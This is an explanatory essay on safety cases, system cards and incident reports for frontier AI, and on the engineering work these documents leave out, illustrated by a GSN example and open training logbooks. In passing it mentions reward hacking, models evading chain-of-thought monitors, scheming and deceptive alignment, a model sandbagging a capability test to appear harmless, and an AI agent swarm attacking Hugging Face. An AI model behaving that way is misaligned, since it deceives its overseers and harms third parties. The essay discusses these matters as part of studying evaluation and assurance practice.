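# Safety cases, incident reports and the engineering work behind AI systems

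## What are safety cases, incident reports and post-mortems, and how can they differ from the work?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil, defence and rail have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the idea. These companies also publish system cards and risk reports about their models, and incident reports when something goes wrong. Few outsiders can watch the engineers at work, so regulators, customers and researchers judge the risk largely from these documents. Their judgements are reliable only to the extent that the documents match engineering practice, meaning what the people and AI agents who build, test and run a system actually do.

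### The safety case

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the conclusion, for instance that releasing a certain model to the public creates no unacceptable risk. The evidence consists of test results, expert reports and records. The argument explains why this evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "objectives" instead of "claims" and adds a fourth component, the scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

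Their sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model shows how specific each part can be. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the model would be unable to cause such harm even if it tried. As evidence, the developer provides test results with the scripts that produced them, reports from outside testers, and a record of how experts chose the capability limits. The scope allows for a year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software and a set amount of further training. Once the model reaches those limits, the developer must write a new case.

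Readers of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A checklist of good practices or a set of test results is not a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough. The developer normally writes the case before a large decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish the safety case from the safety framework, which is a company's standing policy on dangerous capabilities and covers all of its leading models. A safety case covers one system, and in it the developer must also defend the framework by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

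Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with set design rules, which were once the basis of safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Britain's nuclear industry was an early adopter of safety cases. The government introduced site licences after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and operators came to support their licences with written safety cases. In 1988, fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this a duty in 1992. Rail regulations followed in 1994. The Ministry of Defence also included safety cases in its own standards. In the best-known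 failure of a safety case, a military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after its safety case had been completed.

AI developers, governments and academics began taking an interest in safety cases in 2024. Anthropic researchers adopted a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, published sketches of how the arguments might run, and warned that a full case could fill hundreds of pages. They thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably out of reach, and their ideal was a checkable argument that bounds the probability of catastrophe. Google DeepMind researchers went further by testing a real product. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, they examined whether Gemini models could reason their way around oversight, and used the results to show how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning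 deceptively pursuing aims its developer does not share. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

### System cards, risk reports, incident reports and post-mortems

A system card is a report on a model's training, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes at or near the model's release. Company staff write it for customers, researchers, journalists and officials. Google splits this material between two documents. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). He read the longer document closely and complained of "scores and results where I had no way to tell what they meant". One would expect this complaint about a report that presents evidence without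 an argument, however long the report is.

The person who writes such a report may not have done the engineering work it describes. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Nobody carries out all the training and testing behind a dozen launches, so an author in that position must depend on what colleagues tell them and on how much time those colleagues have to explain it. Robinson said that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

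A risk report covers a narrower subject, the danger a model poses. In it, a developer gives its assessment and reasoning to its own decision-makers and the public. Anthropic issues risk reports periodically, and they can cover unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its assessment of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, including that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that "threat modeling is sufficient". It then gives a list of limitations and a review of the whole assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The report's form is close to that of a safety case.

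An incident report is an account of a harmful or unintended event, written for people outside the team concerned, such as senior managers, affected companies, a regulator or the public. It is sometimes written months after the event. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, is a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing such events. OpenAI published it with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. Which events get reported depends largely on what counts as an incident. Commenting on a separate set of OpenAI guidelines on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz wanted an attempt to count from the moment a model makes it, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model drops it for strategic reasons. This is a good point, because a company that records only completed harm will record few incidents however often its models attempt it.

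A post-mortem is an engineering team's own account of a failure, its causes and the repairs. The team usually writes it within days or weeks, mainly for itself and neighbouring teams. The custom comes from software operations, where many teams write "blameless" post-mortems, which name no culprits, so that engineers will describe their mistakes frankly. An incident report often starts from a post-mortem, and its writer must decide which details outsiders need.

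### How developers train and test a frontier model

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards attempts that score well. Each task comes in an RL environment, which bundles the task with tools and scoring code. For example, an environment might contain a faulty program, a terminal to work in and a set of tests the repaired program must pass. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the attempt. The model usually writes out reasoning text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The developer stores a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did.

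Because graders are fallible, a model can learn to score highly in ways the engineers never intended, which is called reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI recommends, among other things, that staff and AI agents clean up the training data, that engineers tune graders to penalise models that exploit the environment, and that automated graders not see the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

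OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model works inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally it goes to outside users. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Along the way, engineers repair graders, drop bad environments, restart crashed runs and rerun tests that gave odd results. A safety case for the finished model depends on this work, even if the work isn't described in it.

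### What developers have promised and what laws require

OpenAI's commitment to safety cases is recent and still loose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star", but conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. The guidelines include advice on record-keeping and cover only RL training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

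Seven weeks later, in its post of 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI therefore now treats safety cases as something it has. This does not show that they meet the standard it called aspirational in September, since a company can start a process well before it produces good documents. Mowshowitz thought the September guidelines were a good list that would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

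Safety cases came to AI training after an accident, as they had come to the North Sea after Piper Alpha. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September OpenAI had paused some training and cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's commitments centre on risk reports and a public roadmap of dated goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards that would match everything participants in its public bounty programme could find. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. It is less clear what a poor risk report would oblige the company to do. Mowshowitz,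 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), relays the criticism that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's promise to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give adequate assurance about risk. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to be legally required to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.

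Google DeepMind has used the term in its policy for longer. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provided for a safety case review before the external launch of any model that had reached a critical capability level. Google DeepMind expects severe harm to become possible at these levels without further safeguards. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), Google added tracked tiers below the critical levels in September 2026. The report on Gemini 4 Argon contains assessments at both the tracked and critical levels.

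No major AI law yet requires a document called a safety case, but several require something similar. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds a Safety and Security Model Report that contains most of a safety case. In it, the developer must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that OpenAI has committed under these rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

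California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to the news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

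In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The risk assessments it describes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. The legal documents therefore mainly cover deployment, while OpenAI's own guidelines cover training, for which no statute yet requires a comparable argument.

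### Work as imagined, work as done, and three kinds of gap

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which plans and procedures describe, from work as done, which people carry out. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety scientist who made the terms widely known, argued in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that the two always differ, because no procedure anticipates every condition and people adjust to what they find. In his view, these adjustments explain most successes as well as some failures, so a difference between the two doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. For example, OpenAI's guidelines recommend an alert that pings a person on call and automatically pauses the affected training run. This is work as imagined, while work as done would include how often the alert fires for no reason and what the person on call has learned to do when that happens.

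The distinction applies to a safety case even though its top-level claim is about a system, not the people who made it. Buhl and colleagues ask the developer to explain in detail how it produced each piece of evidence and how that evidence was verified. Each explanation describes work, and it can fail in three ways.

A misstatement is a gap in which the document contains a false claim about the work. Suppose a system card states that the team ran its biological-weapons tests on the finished model, when the team ran them on a version from three weeks earlier. This can happen without anyone lying, since the author may have written the sentence when the earlier version was still the release candidate. A reader with access to the test logs could find the error in an afternoon.

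A document with an omission is true but leaves out work that its author could have described. Suppose a safety case reports that a monitor caught 98 of 100 planted attacks, but leaves out that engineers rewrote the monitor's instructions eleven times while testing it against the same hundred attacks. The figure is accurate but a poor guide to how the monitor will handle new attacks. Most omissions are harmless, since no document could include everything that engineers did and no reader would want it to, but a reader cannot tell from the document alone whether the missing work matters.

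Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use without stating it. They could put some of it into words if asked, and a document that lacks this part has simply left it out. Other tacit knowledge is missing because people cannot put it into words. For example, an engineer might halt a training run because the curves on her screen look wrong to her, but afterwards be unable to give a rule that would let a colleague make the same call. A truthful author with unlimited space could record that she stopped the run and when, but not how she knew to stop it.

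## How does a safety case turn engineering work into an argument?

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case as a diagram, with claims in boxes and arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. One widely used format is goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in GSN. Whoever draws the diagram has to choose which parts of the engineering work to include, and leaves out most of it.

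### A small safety case in GSN

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its new model, Model M, cannot break into a company's computer network without human help. Its engineers build simulated networks, give the model hacking tools and have it attempt each of ten tasks five times. It fails all 50 attempts. The table sets out a small safety case based on this invented test. The names and shapes follow the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

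| Element | Purpose | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 (rectangle) | A claim | Model M cannot break into a company network without human help |
| Context C1 | Fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | "Cannot" means succeeding in fewer than 10% of attempts; the test consists of ten tasks on simulated networks |
| Strategy S1 (parallelogram) | Explains how lower claims support a higher one | Argue from the model's failure at realistic tasks when engineers helped it as much as they could |
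| Assumption A1 (oval marked A) | A statement deliberately left without support | The attempts were independent and the tools worked |
| Goal G2 | A supporting claim | Model M succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts at the test tasks |
| Goal G3 | A supporting claim | The test tasks are no harder than breaking into a real company network |
| Goal G4 | A supporting claim | No attacker would get better results from the model than the engineers did |
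| Solutions Sn1, Sn2, Sn3 (circles) | References to evidence | For G2, the log of 50 attempts; for G3, a report by security experts; for G4, the final prompt and tool settings |

By drawing the case this way, the developer asserts that G1 is true if G2, G3 and G4 are all true. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

An author working from the top down starts with the goal and looks for evidence to support it. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also allows the author to start from existing evidence and work up to a claim. A reader would want to know how the engineers arrived at G1, but the finished diagram looks the same either way. They may have decided on G1 before running any tests, or they may have hoped to show that Model M could not even map a network, found that it could, and settled for a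 claim about complete break-ins.

Suppose the engineers wrote sixteen tasks and dropped six, leaving the ten mentioned in the context. They dropped four because a misconfigured network made the task impossible, and two because the model got in through a flaw in the simulation that no real network would have. Both are good reasons to drop a task. But deciding whether a success was genuine takes judgement, and the two successes they discarded were the model's only ones.

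The strategy works only if the engineers helped the model as much as they could. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so engineers try different wordings and tool settings until they decide to stop. Sn3 contains the prompt they ended with, but not the forty they abandoned or their reason for stopping. If none of the last twenty prompts got the model further into the networks, it made sense to stop. If the model was still improving at the launch date, nobody knows how well it could have done.

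Assumption A1 is that the tools worked. It may rest on a week of repairs, during which engineers fixed a terminal that kept hanging and rebuilt a simulated network that crashed overnight. The engineer who did the repairs may consider A1 the best-supported statement in the diagram, but it appears there only as an oval marked "A", so readers can't see the work behind it.

Sn1 only refers to the log. A solution in GSN contains no claim, so its text is a noun phrase, such as "log of 50 attempts". The phrase leaves out how many attempts the engineers restarted, which odd results they reran, and why they thought 50 was enough.

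GSN is still worth using. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but does let readers see what the argument rests on and challenge it. The diagram helps here because anyone who looks at A1 can see that nothing supports it and ask for the tool logs. In a long prose report, the same assumption might never appear.

### What 50 failures are worth

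How much support does Sn1 give to G2? Let p be the probability that Model M succeeds in any one attempt. The probability that it fails once is 1 − p, and the probability that it fails n times in a row, if the attempts are independent, is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

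(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.942, or about 5.8%. If the model's true success rate were any higher, the engineers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The approximation 3/n gives 6%.

The bound is below the 10% limit in C1, so G2 holds. But it is much higher than most people would expect from the word "cannot". A model with a 5.8% success rate has about a 45% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent tries, and many attackers can try ten times. The developer has made the claim much weaker by defining "cannot" in a context box.

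Now suppose that the network scanner, one of the model's tools, failed silently in 20 of the attempts. It returned an empty list, so the model found nothing to attack. Those attempts would have failed however capable the model was, so they aren't evidence of what it can do. Excluding them leaves 30 attempts, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

The claim still holds, but only narrowly. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, which G2 is supposed to exclude, would have no successes in 50 working attempts about 0.5% of the time, and none in 30 about 4.2% of the time. The faulty scanner therefore made such a model about eight times as likely to pass.

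Even the 9.5% bound may be too low, because it rests on the assumption that the scanner failed at random. If the scanner failed on large networks and worked on small ones, the remaining 30 attempts were all on small networks, and the bound applies only to those. A reader needs to know when the scanner failed, as well as how often, to decide which figure to use.

### When an omission matters

An omission matters if disclosing it would change a reasonable reader's confidence in the claim. Authors can use this test to decide what to leave out. A reasonable reader here is someone who understands the evidence and has no stake in the outcome. The next table applies the test to five versions of the events behind the same log.

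| What happened | Evidence that remains | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 attempts were sound | 0 successes in 50 | 5.8% |
| The scanner failed in one attempt | 0 in 49 | 5.9% |
| The scanner failed in 20 attempts | 0 in 30 | 9.5% |
| Engineers wrongly dismissed one success as a quirk of the simulation | 1 in 50 | 9.1% |
| The five attempts at each task always succeed or fail together | 0 in 10 | 25.9% |

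The fourth bound allows for one success, so it comes from solving (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.05. One success misjudged as a failure raises the bound almost as much as 20 dead attempts. The last row has the highest bound, although nothing broke and the test was run correctly. The engineers assumed that 50 attempts at ten tasks were as informative as attempts at 50 separate tasks. If they were wrong, the developer can no longer defend a 10% limit.

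Only the last row pushes the bound over the limit. The developer should still have disclosed the 20 dead attempts, because they should lower the reader's confidence even if the verdict stays the same. If C1 had set the limit at 6%, the verdict would have changed too, while at 50% hardly any reader would have cared. Whether a piece of missing work matters therefore depends on which claim it supports.

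The test also applies to work that would help the developer. If skilled attackers tried prompts for two months without success, G4 would be much more believable, and a developer that left this out would weaken its own case.

The test is hard to apply because only the author knows what is missing, and the author has to guess how readers would react to it. Authors who expect the model to pass may be too quick to decide that a fault made no difference. They may also make the mistake of judging faults one at a time. One dead attempt moves the bound by a tenth of a percentage point, but an author who excuses each one separately could excuse all 20. It is safer to apply the test to the whole list of known faults at once.

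Fortiss, a German research institute, describes a "defeater" in GSN as a challenge that can target any element of the argument. To disclose the scanner failure, the developer could add one box, a defeater attached to Sn1, recording that the scanner failed in 20 attempts. The developer could then either rerun those attempts or accept the higher bound.

### Does an argument have to tell the story?

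Some engineers would object that all this misunderstands what a safety case is for. The best-known argument for tidying up the record comes from software design. *A rational design process: How and why to fake it* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that designers should present an orderly process even though they never follow one.

Parnas and Clements thought it obvious that nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from a statement of requirements. The neat examples in textbooks show the process their authors wish they had followed. In practice, customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the facts they need only during the work, and some of these force them to backtrack. Requirements change for outside reasons, people make mistakes, and designers bring along favourite ideas or reuse code from another project.

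They advised following the ideal process as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced. The ideal process guides designers who might otherwise be overwhelmed by a large project, and even an imperfect attempt to follow it saves some backtracking. If every project follows the same process, managers can measure progress and outsiders can review it. New staff can read a description of the program as it is, without retracing its history. They cited as evidence a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, an American military aircraft, which testers and maintainers were still using years after the software entered service.

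Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, was much less forgiving of tidy documents. The biologist gave this BBC talk in 1963, according to *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"* (Howitt and Wilson, 2014). He complained that the standard paper misrepresents how scientists think, though he was not accusing them of getting their facts wrong. In the results section, they pretend to have collected facts with an empty mind, and in the discussion they pretend to wonder whether the facts mean anything. In reality they begin with an expectation that guides which experiments they run and which observations they treat as relevant. Medawar wanted the discussion moved to the front, so that readers would know what the scientist had been looking for.

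A GSN diagram already does roughly what he asked, because it puts the conclusion at the top. But it does not show how that conclusion influenced the choice of evidence. If the engineers expected Model M to fail, that expectation may have affected which tasks they wrote and which successes they dismissed as flaws in the simulation.

The natural defence is that an argument exists to justify a conclusion, so readers don't need to know how its author reached it. Medawar himself said that "discovery and justification are almost always different processes", according to the website Today in Science History. Parnas and Clements compared their documents to mathematical proofs. A mathematician's first proof is often convoluted, and the published one may look nothing like it. Readers lose nothing, because they want to know whether the theorem is true.

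This defence works for proofs because the reader can check every step on the page. It also works for parts of a safety case. If outside experts can inspect the ten tasks, it doesn't matter whether an engineer designed them in a month or an afternoon. The order in which the author thought of G2, G3 and G4 doesn't matter either.

But the log of 50 failures is different, because how the engineers produced it is one of the premises of the argument. Suppose they ran three batches of 50 attempts, changed small details between them, and kept the one batch without a success. A model with a success rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of getting through one batch without a success, but about a 14% chance of doing so in at least one of three. The reader sees the same log either way, but it is much weaker evidence if the engineers picked it from three batches, so the justification is incomplete unless the author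 explains how they got it.

The defence therefore covers how people found the argument, but not how they produced the evidence. Much of the work left out of the Model M diagram, including the discarded tasks, the reruns and the decision to stop, concerns the evidence.

Parnas and Clements allow less freedom to leave such things out than their subtitle suggests. Their one exception to tidying was to record every design alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons. When information was unavailable, they noted the gap where the information belonged. For Model M, this would produce a list of six discarded tasks and forty abandoned prompts, with a line on each, which a reviewer could read in half an hour.

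Another of their rules does not carry over. When a design changes, they wanted every affected document rewritten as if the change had been the plan all along. That is sensible for maintainers, who need to know how the program works now, but it would be a serious mistake for a test plan. If engineers changed the definition of a successful break-in after seeing the results and rewrote the plan to match, the new plan would hide the reader's best reason to doubt the result. Maintainers also work with the program every day and will notice when it does not behave as documented. Readers of a safety case lack that check, and a false claim about a rare disaster can stand for years before anything contradicts it.

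### Hazards and the whole life of the system

So far, the example has covered how well the developer tested the finished model. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI go wrong by starting with the finished model. They work at the University of York, which has a long tradition of research on safety cases, and they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method.

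Their biggest omission is the analysis of hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and safety engineers begin by listing the hazards of a system in its setting. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others, and then someone accountable decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The AI literature tends to begin with a few catastrophic capabilities instead. An influential 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues defines catastrophe in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers would count a model with a badly specified goal as a hazard from the start. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under this definition, it becomes one only when the likely damage reaches billions, and who decides.

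Their criticism applies to Model M. G1 covers break-ins "without human help", so it does not cover a mediocre hacker who uses the model as an assistant. He may well be the more likely danger. An engineer who started by listing hazards, rather than with a test of what the model can do alone, would probably have thought of him.

Feakins and colleagues also object that the AI templates cover too little of a system's life. They think a safety case should grow with the system from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the final tests are one step among many. The AI literature, by contrast, mostly argues that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases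 by pointing to their use in other industries. Researchers who leave out those industries' methods can't claim their experience as support. This is a fair point, whatever one thinks of safety cases' record in those industries.

They illustrate this with a GSN argument of their own. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level has two hazardous events. The model could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developer's aims, or it could be able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, they describe how a developer might reason. Some dangerous knowledge enters the model with its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of it. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many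 requests but not all, so the developer adds further safeguards and formally accepts the remaining risk.

Such a safety case would include much of the missing work, especially the decisions made during training. It would not necessarily include the broken scanner, which is a detail of a single test. The evidence in the example comes from published research on many systems, so the example shows where a developer's records would go but not whether any developer could supply them.

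*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the safety case in another direction. The BIG argument is balanced because it weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, integrated because it connects the technical claims with the ethical and social ones, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice. The full case has four parts, which deal with ethics, the wider system in which the model operates, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models.

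Everything in the Model M diagram would fit inside the BIG argument's part on general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues call the existing work on such models "significant and essential" but want it tied to the settings where people use the models. They argue that a model does no harm by itself, and that a claim about its dangerous capabilities usually contains hidden assumptions about who is using it and what else they have. Feakins and colleagues mainly extend the safety case through time, while the BIG argument extends it to the system and society. The two papers aren't independent, since Ibrahim Habli is an author of both.

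There is a good defence of the AI templates, which were never presented as covering everything. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer's team deliberately limited its paper to deployment decisions and noted that the framework could be adapted to training. They also grant that other papers in the field discuss development, though briefly, and that the testing methods are rigorous. A template for one argument about hacking ability is only one part of a safety case, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for leaving out the rest. Habli and colleagues themselves accept that studies with a narrow focus can offer stronger and more detailed evidence.

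Another argument for the template is that AI differs from aircraft engines in a way that makes late testing unavoidable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older methods fit AI badly. Engineers design an aircraft system to a precise specification, so they can work out in advance how its parts might fail. Developers train a large AI model on a simple objective, without specifying its abilities in this way, and discover afterwards what it can do. The model may also behave differently with a new prompt or after further training. If careful decisions during training do not reveal whether Model M can break into a network, the developer has little choice but to test whether it can.

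This reply largely succeeds for a claim about what a model can do. If Model M really can't break into a network, how its developer trained it hardly matters. But a model that recognised the test might fail on purpose to appear harmless. It could produce exactly the same 50 failures as an incapable model, and more attempts of the same kind would not reveal the difference. To rule this out, the developer would need other evidence, including what the training rewarded and whether earlier versions of the model did better. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include this kind of evidence from the start.

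## What work goes into an AI system that its documents leave out?

A safety case that covers a model's whole development requires records of the work, and frontier developers publish few of them. The fullest public records come from open projects, which release their data, code and logs along with the model. Their models are smaller than the ones that worry regulators, and large companies have more staff and better tools. But the stages of the work are much the same, and many of the same problems occur.

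### The OPT-175B logbook

A language model reads its training text in batches of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each batch, the software adjusts the model slightly to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Each adjustment is called a step, and a large run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps on hundreds of processors (GPUs). The software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so engineers can restart from it if something breaks.

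Hardware often failed while a team at Meta was training OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, in the winter of 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that these failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that the team cycled through more than 100 machines. They estimate that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times. When the loss shot up instead of falling, the engineers had to choose an earlier checkpoint that still seemed sound and continue from it with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. They also tried a simpler method of computing the adjustments, but switched back when progress stalled. In the middle of the run, they moved to a newer version of their training software.

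The paper covers all this in less than a page. Meta also released the engineers' logbook, which has 114 pages according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company did this so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. Few teams have done the same, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European language models, cites the logbook as an example of something teams publish only "on rare occasions".

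*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes some of the entries. Many are as short as "We need to swap out 68", and one is a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The notes also describe early runs that the team wasted because of a bug in the code that splits the model across GPUs. The engineers then abandoned their first full-scale attempt, run 11, for run 12. The paper's section on the training process doesn't mention the wasted runs or the abandoned attempt.

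Even with a 114-page logbook, it is unclear how long training took. Lockwood counts 63 calendar days between the start and end of training, but Susan Zhang, who led the paper, has spoken of 56. Lockwood has not searched the logbook for the missing week. He calculates that the run was making progress between 52% and 59% of the time, depending on which figure is right.

### Choosing and filtering data

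Before training starts, engineers choose the text a model will be trained on. Zhang and colleagues dropped several parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, because they made a smaller test model unstable or "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". The second reason is vague. The Pile includes many medical papers, so a reader who wanted to know how much biology the model had learned would have to ask what "unsuitable" meant. The team also kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by about 66%.

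Engineers often keep choosing data during training. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training its 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that was 92.6% web text from a single dataset, and planned to add other datasets as its team or anyone else developed them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts how the company's team built two new datasets for SmolLM2, a small model, and added them partway through training when the model was falling behind its targets in maths and code. A table of the final data mix therefore shows the result of months of changes that engineers made in response to test scores.

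Someone documenting the training data for Marin's next model, which has 32 billion parameters, could have checked the code and still got it wrong. One of the datasets contained a file of questions from GSM8K, a widely used test of school maths. Engineers changed the preparation code to drop the file, but the computing cluster had already stored a copy of the dataset with the questions in it, and the model trained on that copy.

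Marin discovered that test questions had leaked into its model's training data only because the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The training data had the questions in one format and the standard test used another, which seems to have lowered the score. If the formats had matched, the leak would probably have raised the score, and engineers have much less reason to investigate a good result. The same mistake would be more serious in a safety test, because a model trained on the questions of a refusal test could pass it while still helping with most other dangerous requests.

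### Restarts and changes of setting

Much of the daily work of training is replacing broken hardware. *BLOOM* (2022), a model the same size as OPT-175B, lost one or two GPUs a week during training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs in which a single failure stopped the whole job. The engineers had hardware trouble almost every week. They kept four spare machines ready and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Software now does some of this work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares early runs, in which staff handled every failure by hand, with a run a month later that saved its progress more often and could shut down without losing the latest results.

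Leaving out such restarts usually does no harm, since the model continues from where it was. But hardware can also affect the training itself. When spare chips became scarce, Marin had to move from four groups of chips to three, and the engineers cut the batch from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 so that it would divide by three. They changed it back about 2,500 steps later, on different hardware. While BLOOM was training, a new study from outside the team suggested that large models needed more text than most teams gave them, so BLOOM's engineers decided to train for an extra 25 billion tokens on data the model had already seen.

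Some teams replace judgement with a rule. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a run billed as fully auditable, states that the software skips five steps whenever a measure of the size of the next adjustment exceeds 5. This happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so the run skipped ten steps in all. Such a complete account was easier to give because the model was small and the run was calm. Marin's engineers could not have relied on a rule of this kind to decide what to do when their spikes kept coming back.

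Restarts also make a training run's history harder to plot. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, the steps already run after it are no longer part of the sequence that leads to the final model. *K2-V2* (2025) joins the checkpoints that did lead to the final model and calls the result the "clean" run. Its loss curve leaves out the stretches erased by restarts, but its chart of loss spikes includes the spikes from those stretches. Both choices are reasonable, and the paper labels them. Without the labels, a reader of the loss curve would think the run was much smoother than it was.

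Hugging Face had to discard far more when it restarted training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, after a trillion tokens, roughly 9% of the length of the final run. A bug in how the software seeded random numbers across GPUs had left half of the model's weights badly initialised. The loss curve looked fine, but the engineers noticed a problem because the model did worse on tests than they expected from its predecessor's scores at the same stage.

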